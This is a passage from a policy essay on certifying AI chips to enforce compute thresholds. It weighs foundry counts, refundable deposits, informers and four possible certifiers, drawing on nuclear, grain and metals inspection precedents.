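The most serious objection to the commodity precedent is that an exchange has to judge only the goods people bring to it, whereas a government trying to enforce a compute threshold cares most about chips whose owners don't want to register them. The LME can ignore copper from a smelter that never applies for listing, and no buyer on the exchange is worse off.

Better auditors do not solve this problem. In Gujarat, roughly three in ten eligible plants filed no report in a typical year, and the new rules did not significantly change that. Some had good reasons, such as having closed, but others risked a penalty.

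Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty. Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War its inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them test for traces of undeclared work.

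Uranium enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can detect, while the main traces of computing are heat and electricity use. A site with 10,000 H100s would be hard to hide from the power company, but about 760 are enough to reach the limit in the November rule, and they need less than one megawatt, which is less than many ordinary factories use.

Because so few companies make AI chips, a certifier could count them at the source and then ask each owner to account for the ones it received. The count has to be of finished chips. A silicon wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, but some always fail. If a foundry processes 10,000 wafers and an auditor's estimate of the success rate is off by two percentage points, the error is:

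10,000 × 60 × 0.02 = 12,000 chips

That is enough to reach the November limit almost 16 times over. An auditor at the packaging plant could count the working chips directly and compare the total with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. Each H100 uses five working memory stacks, so a company hiding 12,000 chips would also have to explain 60,000 missing stacks.

A factory count would not help with chips that have already left the factory. Epoch AI's estimate leaves about 4.5 million of them without an identified owner. They will matter less as they age, but only over several years. China also would not let a certifier run by the US government count the AI chips made in Chinese factories.

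Another reply to the objection is to make it harder to own uncertified chips. Banks could refuse to lend against them, chipmakers to service them, and cloud providers to connect them. These measures would work best on large, law-abiding companies, which are the least likely to be hiding anything.

Cheaper loans would not deter a smuggler, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a chip costs $25,000 and its owner borrows 70% of that. A certificate that lowers the interest rate by two percentage points would save the owner $350 a year. If a black-market buyer offers $5,000 more than the normal price, the owner would need over 14 years of interest savings to match it, and the chip would be obsolete by then.

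A refundable deposit could make unregistered resale unprofitable. If the first buyer paid a $6,000 deposit on each chip and got the money back only after proving a registered resale or supervised scrapping, a $5,000 premium would no longer cover the lost deposit. (All these figures are invented.) The deposit would tie up $60 million for an honest buyer of 10,000 chips, so a government would probably have to accept a bank guarantee instead of cash.

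Refusing service has some effect because data centres rely on the maker for replacement parts and software updates. But Shenzhen's repair shops already keep banned chips running without Nvidia's help. Refusing connection could have more effect, since training a large model takes thousands of chips on a fast network. A network switch could require a signed reply from each chip before letting it join. But that would be the kind of built-in control that Nvidia's security chief has rejected, and an owner could try to avoid it by buying switches from another company.

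Informers may be the best source on what remains hidden. An employee exposed Munn & Scott's false floors after the inspectors had missed them. Moving a few thousand chips takes drivers, technicians and accountants, and a reward of a small fraction of the cargo's value could be a fortune to any of them.

### Choosing a certifier

Four kinds of body could certify chips. The ratings below are judgments based on the cases above.

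| Certifier | Independence | Competence | Access to secrets | Acceptance by rival states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A national government | Mixed | Short of inspectors | Strong at home | Low |
| An industry body | Weak | Strong | Limited by rivalry | Low to moderate |
| An exchange | Mixed | Strong on contracts, weak on hardware | Trading data only | Low to moderate |
| A joint international body | Strong if well designed | Would take years to build | Whatever members agree | Highest |

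A government can compel companies to open their records and can prosecute them for lying. Illinois had to do both before grain elevator operators became honest. But the US government has a financial interest in approving H200 exports to China, because it collects a 25% duty on the chips and loses that revenue whenever it refuses a certificate. It would help to give the decision to officials whose budget does not depend on the duty.

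An industry body would know the hardware best. The LBMA shows that a trade association can be strict with its members when fakes and bad bars hurt all of them. But diverted chips don't hurt chip makers this way, and the Semiconductor Industry Association has argued against mandatory tracking. The grain agencies of the 1970s show the risk of letting companies sit on the board that hires their own inspector. Rival makers would also hesitate to show each other their designs or customer lists, though they might show them to a laboratory bound by secrecy.

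An exchange has a commercial interest in accurate descriptions, but it earns more when more goods qualify. In its request for comment on compute futures, the CFTC asks whether exchanges should have to share information with every provider whose prices feed a contract. It also asks about the risk of money laundering and the difficulty of identifying customers. If the CFTC imposed such duties, exchanges would learn a lot about who rents capacity. But they would see only the capacity that reaches the market, and many large companies never rent out their chips.

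A joint body is the only candidate that China might accept as readily as the United States. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued secret nuclear programmes, set a precedent in 1991 by creating a common agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. Neither country has to take the other's word, and the IAEA also inspects both.

The two sides could adapt the copper trade's sealed-packet procedure to chips. An American and a Chinese laboratory would each test chips from the same random sample and exchange results simultaneously, and a laboratory in a third country would settle disagreements. None of the laboratories would need a maker's private root key. Public keys and production totals would be enough to identify and count chips. Testing maximum performance would also require design data, which makers would be much less willing to share.

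A joint body would take years to negotiate and staff. Even the Federal Grain Inspection Service, which had a law, a budget and an existing workforce, was slow to fill its posts. Until then, a government could write the standard, assign independent laboratories by lottery and publish enough of their results for foreigners to check. China might still reject certificates issued under a US scheme, but it could no longer object that only the US government had seen the evidence.
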